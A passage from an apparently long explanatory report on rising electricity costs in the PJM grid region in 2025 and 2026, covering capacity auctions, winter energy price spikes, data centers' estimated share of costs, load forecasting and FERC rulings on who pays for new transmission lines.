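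Maryland paid $200 million in direct rebates in 2025 and provided another $100 million in relief through its Utility RELIEF Act in 2026, according to a statement from the governor's office in Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs Across Maryland* (2026). Maryland has roughly 2.4 million households, so the 2025 rebates averaged a little over $80 per household. That would cover less than four months of the increase in the example. Rebates and credits also don't lower the capacity price, so suppliers still owe PJM the full amount. The money for the relief has to come from taxpayers, other charges on bills, or funds that the state could have spent on something else.

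The cost of energy was voters' top concern in the congressional elections of November 2026, according to DiGangi's *Energy affordability tops voter concerns in election set to shake up Congress* (2026), published on election day. Exit polls also found that large majorities of voters opposed building data centers in their own communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). This opposition can't be attributed to electricity prices alone, since people also object to data centers' noise and their use of land and water.

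Before the election, utility executives speaking to investors had promoted the data centers waiting to connect to their systems. Afterward, according to Lutz (2026) in *2026 Q3 earnings roundup*, they stressed that demand was growing for many reasons and that they shared the public's concern about affordability. They also emphasized their good relations with incoming officials, some of whom would have a say over the rates utilities could charge.

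### Energy costs rose more than capacity costs

Capacity costs explain most of New Jersey's bill increase in June 2025, but less of the change in wholesale costs over the following year. Monitoring Analytics compared wholesale costs in the first half of 2026 with those in the first half of 2025, in dollars per megawatt-hour.

| Part of wholesale cost | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Increase |
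|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $49.21 | $72.68 | $23.47 |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 | $13.22 |
| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 | $1.06 |
| Grid balancing and administration | $1.73 | $2.32 | $0.59 |
| Total | $76.16 | $114.50 | $38.34 |

The total wholesale bill grew from $30.1 billion to $46.3 billion, while customers used only 2.5 percent more electricity than a year earlier. Capacity costs tripled and accounted for 34 percent of the increase, but energy accounted for 61 percent.

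The comparison also covers the period when capacity prices changed most, because five of the six months in 2025 came before the new price took effect. By contrast, capacity prices were high in both July 2025 and July 2026. Wholesale costs rose by $28.51 per megawatt-hour between those two months, and energy accounted for $24.49 of the increase and capacity for only $1.79.

### The January 2026 cold spell

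Much of the increase in energy costs came from January 2026, when Winter Storm Fern brought severe cold to the region late in the month. Wholesale power averaged $191.00 per megawatt-hour that month, including $155.39 for energy. The January 2025 total was $92.97, according to Monitoring Analytics (2026). Excluding January from both years reduces the first-half increase from about $38 to about $24 per megawatt-hour.

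Cold weather raises the price of gas because homes need it for heating at the same time as power plants need it for generation. Many plants buy their gas shortly before they use it. Monitoring Analytics collected purchase records for 24 to 31 January and found that plants had bought about 69 percent of their gas a day ahead and 6 percent on the day they burned it, and had arranged only about a quarter before the storm. PJM also paid some plants extra because the market price did not cover the cost of running them. These payments came to $10.82 per megawatt-hour in January, up from 68 cents in December.

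Fuel was still only the second-largest cause of higher energy prices. Over the first half of 2026, the average price in PJM's real-time energy market rose by $20.79 per megawatt-hour. The market monitor attributes $7.26 of this to fuel and related costs and $9.43 to penalties that PJM's pricing software applies when power lines are overloaded.

PJM normally prevents a transmission line from overloading by running a more expensive plant on the far side of the bottleneck. If no plant can help, operators may let the flow exceed the line's limit, and PJM's software then prices the overload at a default penalty of $2,000 per megawatt-hour. This raises energy prices in the area the line serves. The penalties accounted for about $6 billion of energy costs in the first half of 2026, up from $2.1 billion a year earlier.

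The monitor argues that PJM applied most of these penalties wrongly. PJM often sets the limit in the software below the line's actual rating, typically by 5 percent, so the penalty can take effect while the line still has room. On PJM's 500-kilovolt lines, which carry large amounts of power over long distances, overloads rose from 1,865 pricing intervals to 8,920, mainly during Fern. PJM had lowered the limit in 95 percent of those cases. The monitor says penalties triggered this way are incorrect about 94 percent of the time, and that PJM should not lower limits without much better analysis.

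A safety margin on a power line is reasonable in a storm, and high prices at a bottleneck encourage plants beyond it to produce more, but neither justifies charging customers a shortage price when there is no shortage. If the monitor is right, PJM could have avoided part of the increase by changing how it runs its software, without waiting for new plants or lines.

When a transmission line is full, customers pay more for energy than power plants receive, and PJM returns part of the difference to them. In the first quarter of 2026, this difference was $2 billion, four times as much as a year earlier, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026). Customers recovered only 55.3 percent of the difference from June 2025 to March 2026.

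Customers' contracts determined how quickly the January prices reached them. Large businesses in New Jersey that stay on default supply pay the current market price for energy, so they paid the January prices immediately. Households there had fixed supply prices, and the companies that had sold those contracts carried the risk. The state held its next auction less than two weeks after the storm. The price of new three-year contracts for PSE&G's customers rose only about 2 percent, from 10.7 to 10.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, which suggests that bidders did not expect many more months like January.

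### Wires and the longer trend

The size of the increase in capacity costs also depends on the starting year. *PJM Wholesale Cost Updates Based on IMM Data* (2026) gives annual averages from the market monitor's figures, not adjusted for inflation. Capacity cost $12.64 per megawatt-hour in 2015, fell to $3.65 in 2024, and averaged $12.98 in 2025. Some of the increase in June 2025 was therefore the end of a period of unusually cheap capacity, though the $19.61 of early 2026 was well above the 2015 level. Transmission costs rose in nearly every year and more than doubled, from $8.90 to $18.77. No single increase was large enough to attract as much attention as the 2024 auction, but over the decade rising transmission costs added far more to the cost of a megawatt-hour than rising capacity costs did.

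Wholesale figures leave out the cost of local distribution wires. Utilities recover that cost through rate cases, in which they ask the state commission for more revenue. Nationally, regulators approved 64 percent of the money utilities requested over the past five years, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report covered in *Retail electric rate increases outpace inflation with prices set to rise higher* (Martucci, 2026). Utilities requested $4.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to a count by the advocacy group PowerLines reported in *US electric, gas utility rate requests spike to $4.5B in Q3* (Walton, 2026). Because that total is national and includes gas utilities, it is only a rough indication of what PJM households will pay.

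Charges outside the supply auction can also raise household bills. In February 2025, NJBPU projected that Atlantic City Electric's average customer would pay $190.62 a month from June. A year later, it listed the average customer's current bill as $201.54. The auction had already set supply prices for that period, so most of the extra $10.92 probably came from delivery charges and surcharges. At PSE&G, the projected and later bills differed by 75 cents.

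## How much of the cost data centers caused, 2025 and 2026

PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates that data centers added $29.4 billion to the cost of the four capacity auctions held from July 2024 to July 2026. That is 46 percent of the $63.6 billion total.

To get this figure, the monitor removes data center demand from PJM's forecast, which lowers the amount of capacity PJM needs, and calculates what each auction would then have cost. It attributes the difference from the actual cost to data centers. The table combines the results that Monitoring Analytics published in July 2026 with those in its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026).

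| Delivery year | Data center demand in PJM's forecast | Auction cost | Added by data centers | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | 7,927 MW | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 64% |
| 2026/2027 | 11,993 MW | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/2028 | 17,071 MW | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/2029 | 21,470 MW | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |
| All four | | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% |

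The July 2024 auction, for 2025/2026, gives the clearest result because PJM held it before the price collar existed. According to Lahvis and colleagues, data centers raised the cost of that auction by 174 percent but increased the capacity PJM bought by only 1.7 percent. PJM pays every seller the same price, so a little extra demand raises the cost of all the capacity it buys.

Forecast data center demand nearly tripled over the four auctions, but the cost attributed to it fell by about a third. That cost is the difference between the actual auction and a rerun without data centers. The price collar shrank the difference because its ceiling held down the price in the actual auction and its floor held up the price in the rerun. Without data centers, the 2026/2027 auction would have cost about $8.9 billion, or an average of about $182 per megawatt-day, just above the floor of $177.24.

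Lahvis and colleagues also report the monitor's finding that, without the cap, data centers would have raised the cost by 278 percent for 2026/2027 and 283 percent for 2027/2028, instead of 82 and 66 percent. The monitor estimates that those auctions would then have cost $19.3 billion and $26.3 billion. By those percentages, data centers would have added about $14 billion and $19 billion.

The monitor also estimates that data centers added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to wholesale costs in the first half of 2026, when those costs averaged $114.50. This was more than half of what customers paid for capacity, but at most 29 percent of the increase in wholesale costs from the first half of 2025, because energy prices had risen even more. For January to July, the estimate was $10.48, according to Utility Dive (2026). It fell partly because the 2026/2027 auction took effect in June, and the monitor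 attributes a smaller data center cost to that auction.

### What the estimate measures

Households pay only part of the $29.4 billion, because factories, shops and data centers pay for capacity too. For 2028/2029, the forecast included 21,470 megawatts of data center demand, about 13 percent of a summer peak of roughly 165,000 megawatts. If all of these data centers open and pay according to their share of the peak, they will pay about $2.1 billion of the $16.4 billion total. Everyone else will pay about $14.3 billion, compared with $10.1 billion in an auction without data centers. On these rough figures, households and other customers would pay two-thirds of the $6.3 billion that data centers added. They would pay more if some data centers opened late or not at all.

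The monitor counts all data centers, not only those that run AI, and some of them were operating long before capacity prices rose. It counts only capacity costs, but Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centers were also raising customers' energy and transmission costs.

The estimate also isn't a share of the blame, because removing a different cause could produce an equally large number. Suppose a region needs 100 units of capacity and has 105 cheap ones. Then a data center that needs 4 units opens, and a plant that supplies 4 cheap units closes. The region now needs 104 units but has only 101 cheap ones, so the price jumps. The price would have stayed low without the data center (100 needed, 101 available) or without the closure (104 needed, 105 available). Separate reruns, each removing one of the two changes, would therefore attribute the whole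 increase to whichever change was removed.

A rerun also assumes that the same plants would have been offered without data centers. Lower prices would probably have led some owners to close their plants, which would have pushed prices back up. The column *Insufficient Data Center Load Forecasting Likely a Big Part of PJM's Problem* (Kelly-Detwiler, 2025) quotes the monitor as accepting that supply and demand might have become tight anyway, but slowly enough to give the market more time to respond.

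### Paying for data centers before they open

Most of the estimated cost comes from data centers that PJM expected but that had not yet opened. They accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction, and for $21.3 billion of the $23.1 billion in the first three auctions, according to Utility Dive. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that expected data centers added 61 percent to the cost of the December auction and existing ones added 4 percent.

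The forecast for that auction included 4,053 megawatts of existing data center demand and 13,018 megawatts of expected growth. A megawatt of either adds the same amount to PJM's requirement. But the monitor removed the growth first, which lowered the price so much that also removing the existing data centers saved little more.

The split does show how much customers' costs depend on PJM's forecast. PJM forecasts most demand with statistical models based on past electricity use, the weather and the economy. *Questions for PJM Subject Matter Experts* (Sussler, 2026), written on behalf of Maryland's consumer advocate, explains that PJM relies on requests from utilities for data centers. Each July, PJM asks utilities and other suppliers what large loads they expect. It receives their answers in September, reviews them in the autumn and publishes its forecast in January.

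Utilities often learn of a data center when a developer asks for a connection, and developers may ask several utilities in different states. Some applicants are speculators who buy land and request power so they can sell the project. If a developer applies to three utilities for one 300-megawatt data center, each utility might report 300 megawatts, and PJM could forecast 900. Kelly-Detwiler cites a former Google director's estimate that utilities might receive five to ten requests for every data center that is built.

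According to Kelly-Detwiler, PJM barely reduced the utilities' figures in its 2025 forecast, which it used for both the July and December auctions that year. In October 2025, PJM staff proposed that utilities ask developers about duplicate projects and that state commissions review the figures before PJM used them. They also suggested that large-load customers post financial security for the capacity they planned to buy, according to Utility Dive.

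### The January 2026 forecast

PJM applied stricter tests in its next forecast. *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) describes how PJM divided projects into "firm" and "non-firm." A firm project generally had a signed service agreement or a construction commitment, and only firm projects could affect the capacity auction. Unless a utility had evidence for a different figure, PJM assumed that a data center would use 70 percent of the power it requested. It also assumed that reaching full demand would take at least three years.

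Under these rules, a firm request for 300 megawatts would count as 210 megawatts after three years or more. A non-firm request of the same size would typically count as zero until 2030. PJM would then count it as 105 megawatts, half the figure for the firm request, and often reduce it further to fit national projections of data center growth. PJM also left out some factories, including an electric-vehicle battery plant near Chicago, because its economic models already allowed for industrial growth.

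The rules made less difference where data centers were already common. PJM accepted Dominion's own assumptions about usage and growth because past demand supported them, and it classified all of Dominion's projected demand as firm. It also accepted a higher usage rate from American Electric Power (AEP), whose territory includes much of Ohio. The Dominion and AEP zones together accounted for 89 percent of the large-load demand that PJM recorded in July 2025.

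PJM cut its forecast for the summer of 2028 by 4,414 megawatts, or 2.6 percent. PJM (2026) attributes the cut to the stricter review and to new assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy. Utility Dive reports that, for the summer of 2026, large-load adjustments lowered the forecast by 0.7 percent, economic changes by 0.5 percent and electric vehicle changes by 0.1 percent. If the proportions are similar for 2028, the stricter review explains only about half of the cut.

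The think tank R Street Institute saw the lower forecast as evidence that asking for financial commitments was working, and its *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* suggested that the shortage for 2027/2028 might even become a surplus. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought projects were running late but demand was as strong as ever. PJM's longer-term figures fit the Jefferies view better, because PJM raised its forecast of annual growth over the next ten years from 3.1 to 3.6 percent. The July 2026 auction used the new forecast and still fell about 6,800 megawatts short.

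A month after the December 2025 auction, PJM lowered its forecast for the summer of 2027 by about 4,000 megawatts, which reduced that auction's shortfall from about 6,500 megawatts to 2,600. Customers would probably have paid the same if PJM had used the lower forecast in the auction, because supply would still have fallen short and the price would still have reached the cap.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

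In May 2026, PJM published a comparison of forecast and actual demand from large loads. Across the zones listed in PJM (2026), actual demand in July 2025 adds up to about 8,170 megawatts, about 6 percent more than the roughly 7,720 megawatts PJM had forecast in January 2025.

PJM's figures show none of the demand it expected in three zones, but it had forecast only 157 megawatts for them in total. PJM notes that it has no historical data for these zones, so the zeros in its comparison may mean that the utilities did not supply figures.

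Actual demand was also close to the 7,927 megawatts that PJM had assumed for 2025/2026 in the July 2024 auction. This suggests that customers that year were not paying for large numbers of data centers that did not exist, although the two figures may not cover the same users. Boyd (2026), which presented the comparison for PJM, noted that some of the data might include more than data centers.

The later auctions depend on forecasts of much higher demand. PJM's figure for 2028/2029 is more than two and a half times what large loads used in July 2025, and the accuracy of a forecast made six months ahead is little evidence that one made more than two years ahead will be accurate. Sussler also asked PJM whether utilities had all measured demand in the same way, and whether the large loads' peaks coincided with the whole grid's peak. If the peaks came at different times, the figures would overstate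 how much capacity these users needed. Sussler wanted PJM to track how quickly data centers increase their demand, how much of their contracted power they use, and how many projects developers cancel.

### Whether PJM undercounts its power plants

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* that PJM credits existing plants with about 4 gigawatts too little capacity, and so needs fewer new ones. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on power and data centers. Using PJM's manual and public data, they rebuilt the simulation that PJM uses to set its capacity requirement and changed two of its assumptions.

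One change concerns gas turbines, which produce more power in cold air because it is denser. The gain averages 8.4 percent in the winter months, according to PJM's own figures. But PJM limits plants to their summer output in all its simulations, even those of winter storms.

The other change concerns protection against freezing. PJM bases failure rates on past performance, so the mass failures during the 2014 polar vortex and Winter Storm Elliott still reduce the credit gas plants receive. By January 2024, more than 400 generating units had reported improvements to their winter protection. Boswall and colleagues assume that these improvements had removed half of plants' tendency to fail together in cold weather by 2025/2026, and remove a further tenth in each later year.

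With both changes, they find that PJM needed between 2,900 and 4,500 megawatts less capacity, depending on the year. In the July 2024 auction, the price would have been about $135 instead of $270, saving $6.7 billion, and PJM would have bought only 14 megawatts less. In the July 2025 auction, the price would have been $230 instead of $329, saving $4.9 billion. The combined savings are close to $12 billion, with a range of $8.0 billion to $14.5 billion. They find no savings in the next two auctions, because supply was so short that the price would have reached the cap anyway.

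The case for counting plants' extra winter output is strong. In its review for PJM, E3 criticized the method for counting less output in hot weather without counting more in cold weather. PJM tested the change in May 2025 and found that it cut simulated hours of winter shortage by a third. The market monitor had estimated in September 2024 that the change would have saved between $2.7 billion and $8.0 billion in the July 2024 auction. PJM would still have needed to check whether its power lines could deliver the extra output, and as far as Boswall and colleagues know, it never did. A PJM task force approved a proposal to use winter ratings, but a senior members' committee did not.

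The assumption about freezing is less certain. Plants have performed better since Elliott, when 24 percent of PJM's generation failed. About 9 percent failed in major storms in January 2024 and January 2025, and about 10 percent in Winter Storm Fern in 2026. But three storms are a small sample, and the 50 percent figure is the authors' own judgment. The savings estimate also assumes that sellers would have made the same offers under different rules.

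Boswall and colleagues' estimate and the monitor's can both be right. Boswall and colleagues attribute $6.7 billion of the July 2024 auction's cost to PJM's undercounting, and the monitor attributes $9.3 billion to data centers. The two estimates add up to $16 billion, more than the auction's total cost, because they overlap. The price was high because data centers had added demand and PJM had reduced the credit it gave to plants, and reversing either change would have lowered it sharply.

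The two explanations were less evenly matched by 2028/2029. Boswall and colleagues' changes would reduce the shortfall from 6,800 megawatts to about 3,000, while removing 21,470 megawatts of data center demand would eliminate it.

### Slow connections and unreliable gas plants

NRDC blames the July 2024 price on data centers, unreliable gas plants, delays in connecting new plants to the grid, and PJM's failure, since corrected, to count two plants that customers were paying to keep open.

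NRDC says customers are paying for the equivalent of 20 new power plants to make up for gas plants that fail. That figure probably overstates the effect on price, because PJM estimates the net effect of its stricter crediting and related changes at only about 2,600 megawatts.

NRDC and SemiAnalysis also disagree about what went wrong. NRDC thinks PJM used to give gas plants too much credit, so customers paid for reliability they did not get, while SemiAnalysis thinks PJM now gives gas plants too little. PJM could have made both mistakes, one before 2024 and the other since. But NRDC wants stricter requirements for gas plants to perform in winter, while SemiAnalysis wants PJM to credit improvements that plant owners have already made.

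They agree that PJM connects new plants too slowly. NRDC counted almost 286 gigawatts of clean energy and storage projects waiting to connect, and estimated that even a fraction of them could save customers up to $7 billion. To speed up connections, PJM let 51 projects, mostly gas, move ahead in line in May 2025 under its Reliability Resource Initiative. It accepted 39 of the 47 gas projects that applied but only 5 of the 31 battery projects, although NRDC says all but one of the battery projects could have been running by 2030. By August 2026, 41 of the 51 projects remained, and Boswall and colleagues report that none will produce power before 2030.

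PJM argues that faster connections would not have been enough. In a May 2026 report that Lahvis and colleagues quote, it said that the speed of data center growth and the slow response of supply would have "guaranteed a severe physical mismatch" even if every process had worked perfectly. PJM similarly attributed the December 2025 shortfall to a surge in data center demand and problems in global supply chains.

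PJM's argument is more convincing for the later auctions than for the one in July 2024, when the price was on the steep part of PJM's demand curve and a few thousand more megawatts of supply would have lowered it considerably. Some of the projects waiting to connect could plausibly have provided that much if PJM had processed them sooner. By December 2025, PJM was 6,500 megawatts short and expected 13,000 megawatts of new data center demand. Faster processing would have reduced the shortage, but developers would also have needed turbines, permits and financing to build enough plants in time.

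### Whether growth can lower average rates

Boswall and colleagues argue that data centers could make electricity cheaper for other customers by helping to pay the large fixed costs of the power system. For example, if a utility spends $1 billion a year on its wires and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, customers pay an average of $100 per megawatt-hour for wires. If data centers then buy another 2 million megawatt-hours and serving them costs the utility another $100 million a year, the average falls to about $92. If serving them costs another $300 million, the average rises to about $108. Growth lowers the average only when serving the new demand costs less per megawatt-hour than serving existing customers.

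Transmission costs in PJM show a small benefit of this kind. In the first half of 2026, transmission cost $8.05 billion, or $19.88 per megawatt-hour used. If customers had used no more electricity than a year earlier, the same total would have come to $20.38 per megawatt-hour. Growth in demand therefore saved customers about 50 cents per megawatt-hour, though not all of that growth came from data centers.

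The $11.11 that data centers added through the capacity market was more than 20 times as large as the transmission benefit. New demand normally adds its own costs to a shared system, but in PJM's capacity auction it also raised the price customers paid for capacity from plants they were already using. The transmission benefit shrinks if utilities have to build new lines for the data centers and charge everyone for them.

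## Who pays for new power lines, 2024 to 2026

A new data center needs a connection to the grid and may also need stronger lines many miles away. The power plants that supply it need connections too. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes how PJM's rules assign the costs of these connections and lines.

| Type of project | Who plans it | Who pays |
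|---|---|---|
| Regional lines | PJM | Zones across PJM, by peak demand and modelled power flow |
| Local lines and substations, including many data center connections | The local utility | Everyone in the utility's zone, by peak demand |
| Upgrades for a new power plant | PJM | The plant's developer |

PJM divides half the cost of each of the largest regional lines among all zones according to their peak demand, and the other half according to a computer model of how much each zone uses the line. For a $1 billion line, a zone with 5 percent of peak demand pays $25 million of the first half. If the zone accounts for 10 percent of the line's modeled use, it also pays $50 million of the second half. For smaller regional projects, PJM uses only the model.

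The model estimates which customers use a line, but they may not be the ones whose growth made it necessary. Electricity spreads over every available path, so a line built for data centers in Virginia also carries some power to homes in Maryland.

Utilities plan local projects themselves, and PJM checks only that these projects will not make the wider grid less reliable. The utility adds the cost to its annual transmission charges. Every electricity supplier in the utility's zone then pays a share based on its customers' demand at peak times.

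The developer of a power plant must pay for any grid upgrades that would not be needed without it. The cost can be large and unpredictable. PJM first estimated that upgrades for a 125-megawatt solar and battery project in Maryland would cost $1.25 million, then raised the estimate to nearly $72 million, according to Utility Dive. The developer, RWE Clean Energy, withdrew the project and complained to FERC, which found that RWE had not shown that PJM broke its rules.

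In principle, a supplier that requests new transmission service for a data center is subject to the same rule. But a utility that already has service can add a data center by notifying PJM and amending its agreement. The upgrades then usually go into the utility's local plan, and customers across the zone share the cost.

### When a data center raises other customers' costs

Suppose a zone's transmission system costs $2 billion a year and serves 19,000 megawatts of peak demand. A 1,000-megawatt data center then joins and pays the same rate per megawatt as everyone else. The effect on other customers depends on how much the new lines it needs cost.

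| Yearly cost of new lines | Data center pays | Change for all other customers |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $102.5 million | $52.5 million less |
| $105 million | $105 million | Almost none |
| $200 million | $110 million | $90 million more |

The break-even point is the existing cost multiplied by the new demand and divided by the old demand, or $2 billion × 1,000 ÷ 19,000, which is about $105 million a year. If the data center's new lines cost less than that, it helps pay for the existing grid, but if they cost more, other customers help pay for the new lines. The claim that data centers spread costs can therefore be true in some places, and the claim that they shift costs can be true in others.

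The invented zone's rate of about $105,000 per megawatt is close to PJM's real average, which is about $103,000 based on transmission costs in the first half of 2026 and the forecast summer peak.

In July 2026, Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's residential customers, gave its own example in *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify ‘show cause’ order*. In the example, a 200-megawatt data center needs $232 million of new lines, which cost $36 million in their first year. Other customers pay $15 million of that, or 42 percent, and the data center pays the remaining $21 million, again $105,000 per megawatt.

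The first-year cost is higher than the long-run yearly cost because a utility normally earns a return on the part of its investment it has not yet recovered, and that part shrinks each year. But the example gives a rough way to compare construction costs with yearly charges. If lines cost 15.5 percent of their construction cost in the first year, as they do here, a data center breaks even at about $680,000 of new lines per megawatt, compared with the $1.16 million assumed in the Maryland example.

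There is some evidence that real costs are in that range. Buckeye, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth in Dominion's zone, mostly from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. That is about $1.2 million per megawatt, well above the break-even point. This figure is an upper bound because it attributes all $12 billion to new demand, and large lines rarely have a single purpose.

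### Data centers that arrive late

The example also assumes that the data center opens on time and uses all the power it requested. Suppose its lines cost $100 million a year, slightly less than the break-even amount, but it opens two years late. Other customers pay an extra $200 million during the delay. Once the data center opens, they save $5 million a year, so they would need 40 years to recover the $200 million. If it opens on time but uses only 500 megawatts, other customers pay about $46 million a year more than before.

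Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2026), a group that supports building more transmission, warns that costs can be added to rates before new demand appears. Its review of pricing methods lists protections including minimum payments, advance payments, financial security and exit charges, and concludes that no single method addresses every concern.

Existing customers have the most to gain or lose where new demand is large compared with the existing system. AES Ohio, the utility around Dayton, forecasts more than 6.3 gigawatts of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak. If all of it arrives, AES Ohio could spend almost twice as much on new lines as its existing system costs each year without raising other customers' rates. If little of it arrives, a small group of customers would have to pay for a system built for nearly three times their demand.

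### The $4.3 billion of connection projects

The most detailed estimate of local costs comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Its *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025) counts $4.3 billion of projects approved in 2024 solely to connect data centers in seven PJM states. The group used utilities' descriptions of their local projects to identify those meant for data centers, then traced each one to its cost in PJM's regional plan.

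Virginia accounted for $1.988 billion and Ohio for $1.299 billion, according to PA Environment Digest (2025). Pennsylvania had 16 projects costing $491.8 million. Many individual connections cost $25 million to $100 million and often included transformers and other equipment on the data center's own property. Data centers had to pay for their own connections in only about 5 percent of the projects, according to Energy Central's *The real cost of connecting data centers to the grid*.

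The $4.3 billion total is a construction cost, which customers will pay over decades. At the ratio in the Maryland example, it would add about $670 million to transmission costs in the first year. Data centers will pay part of that, along with a share of the cost of the existing grid. If the connections serve more than about 6,300 megawatts of data centers, those payments would exceed the yearly cost of the connections. The total therefore does not measure how much households lose, though it also leaves out the regional lines that data centers may need.

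The estimate is a good reason to charge data centers directly for their connections. A substation on a data center's property does little for other customers, so it is easy to identify who caused the cost. If the data center closes, other customers could be left paying for equipment with no other use.

The consultancy Concentric Energy Advisors (2026) argues that charging data centers directly for grid upgrades can leave other customers paying more. It modelled data centers that pay for their own upgrades but are excused from ordinary transmission charges, and found that this would shift $33 billion to $47 billion in costs to other customers over 30 years. The estimate covers the large loads expected in PJM from 2025 to 2030 and is in present value, which gives less weight to later costs.

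In the invented zone, a data center with $50 million of new lines would pay $50 million under this arrangement instead of $102.5 million. Other customers would lose the $52.5 million saving, but they would pay no more than before the data center arrived. Most of the objection would disappear if data centers paid both for their connections and ordinary transmission charges. Data center companies could reasonably reply that they would then be paying for all of their own lines and part of everyone else's.

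### Regional lines and Maryland's complaint

On 11 February 2026, PJM's board approved a net $12.24 billion of regional transmission projects, according to PJM (2026). About $11.8 billion was for new projects and the rest was for changes to earlier ones. If the first-year charge for these lines is also 15.5 percent of their construction cost, they would add about $1.9 billion a year once all are in service, or about 12 percent of what PJM's customers now pay for transmission.

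*PJM approves $11.8 billion transmission plan to serve growing load* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that about $4.8 billion of the work went to Dominion, whose territory includes the world's largest concentration of data centers. Data centers were one reason for the plan. The American Public Power Association, which represents utilities owned by cities and other public bodies, also lists new power plants in southern Virginia, delays to New Jersey's offshore wind projects and larger flows of power toward the east.

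Since early 2024, Maryland has been fighting how PJM divides the cost of new power lines. PJM had asked FERC to approve how it split the cost of an earlier set of lines, which it said were needed because of data center growth and power plant retirements. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel objected in *Transmission operator’s proposal to apportion costs for Virginia data centers violates law* that Maryland would pay heavily for $5 billion of projects that mostly benefited Virginia.

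The Maryland Office of People's Counsel filed a broader complaint on 7 May 2026, this time under section 206. The office says PJM assigned Maryland $2 billion of the $22 billion in projects from PJM's last three rounds of regional planning. It expects this to add $1.6 billion to the state's bills over ten years. That would average less than $6 a month per household if households paid all of it, but businesses will pay part.

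Eighty Maryland lawmakers supported the complaint and said the rules hurt their state disproportionately because it is next to Virginia's "Data Center Alley," according to Utility Dive. Maryland's $2 billion is about 9 percent of the total, which is roughly the state's share of the population in PJM's area. The better argument is that PJM should not divide the cost so evenly if one state's data centers made the lines necessary.

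The complaint asks FERC to make PJM charge the cost of lines needed for data centers to the zones where the data centers are. It also seeks refunds back to the date of filing (Maryland Office of People's Counsel, 2026). Maryland can't solve the problem with its own rules for large customers, because they don't cover costs that PJM assigns to the state for data centers elsewhere.

Charging Dominion's zone would protect Maryland, but the zone's millions of residents would share the cost unless Virginia assigned it to data centers. PJM would also have to decide how much of each line was due to data centers, which is difficult when the same line also replaces a retiring plant's supply or carries power from a new one. The current method does not require that decision, but as a result it can charge customers for growth they did not cause.

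States and utilities have also been negotiating how to share the cost of lines in PJM's longer-term plans. In June 2026 they asked FERC for more time and the option of mediation because they had not agreed.

### Data centers beside power plants

A data center can reduce the need for new lines by connecting directly to a power plant, an arrangement called co-location. It may then draw little or no power from the grid. Utilities in PJM had handled these arrangements in different ways, and PJM had no clear rules for them. FERC opened a case in February 2025 and found on 18 December 2025 that PJM's rules were unjust and unreasonable.

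FERC's order required three new kinds of transmission service, as the Troutman Energy Report, a legal newsletter, explains:

- Interim service lets a data center that wants full access to the grid start before the necessary upgrades are finished, if PJM can interrupt its supply.
- Firm contract service guarantees access to the grid up to an agreed amount.
- Non-firm contract service also has an agreed limit, but PJM can interrupt it.

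A supplier using any of these services must have equipment that keeps the data center's use within its limit. The supplier must also arrange transmission service, even if the data center plans to take no power from the grid. In that case, the agreed amount can be zero megawatts.

FERC settled many of the terms on 18 June 2026. It also extended the new options to customers with on-site generators. PJM's old rules had let some of these customers subtract the generators' output from their demand when PJM calculated their charges, and FERC again found those rules unjust.

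In the invented zone, a 1,000-megawatt data center beside a power plant might contract for only 100 megawatts of firm service. If the charge were proportional to that amount, the data center would pay about $10.5 million a year instead of about $105 million. Other customers would still gain if the arrangement required no new lines, because the data center would pay part of the cost of the existing grid.

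Other customers could be worse off if the plant serving the data center had previously supplied the grid. Utilities might then need new lines to bring in replacement power, and other customers would lose money if those lines cost more than about $10.5 million a year. A new plant built for the data center would not create this problem.

Commissioner Judy Chang agreed with the June decision but warned that data centers using little or no transmission service could shift costs to others if they did not contribute meaningfully to the grid. One possible remedy is a "grid reliance" charge, which a data center would pay for the benefits of being connected even when it draws no power. FERC postponed a decision on this charge until it had seen how the new services worked. Chang supported the delay but said she was ready to act if problems appeared, without waiting for a complaint.

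### FERC's June 2026 order on large loads

On the same day, FERC opened a separate case about data centers that are not beside a power plant, which is most of them. The Energy Secretary had asked FERC in October 2025 to consider standard rules for connecting large loads. In its order to PJM, FERC suggested that these rules should cover new commercial or industrial customers with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts and a high-voltage connection.

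FERC's preliminary finding was that PJM's rules appeared unjust and unreasonable, partly because they did too little to prevent costs from shifting between customers. It told PJM and the utilities that own its lines to defend the rules or propose changes. FERC wanted them to address several gaps:

- PJM's rules do too little to deter duplicate and speculative requests. FERC suggested application fees, growing financial commitments and a requirement to disclose similar requests.
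- State regulators can't easily see which local lines serve data centers. PJM would publish the projects and their estimated costs in one searchable place.
- Utilities may build new lines when cheaper equipment could carry more power over existing ones. They would have to consider these alternatives and explain why they rejected them.
- Customers willing to cut their use when the grid is full have no suitable service. FERC proposed offering them options like those for co-located data centers.

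The order's main financial protection is a cost recovery agreement. A data center's supplier would promise a minimum payment toward the utility's transmission costs and back that promise with financial security. FERC's preliminary view is that the minimum should depend on how many megawatts the supplier requested, whether or not the data center uses them.

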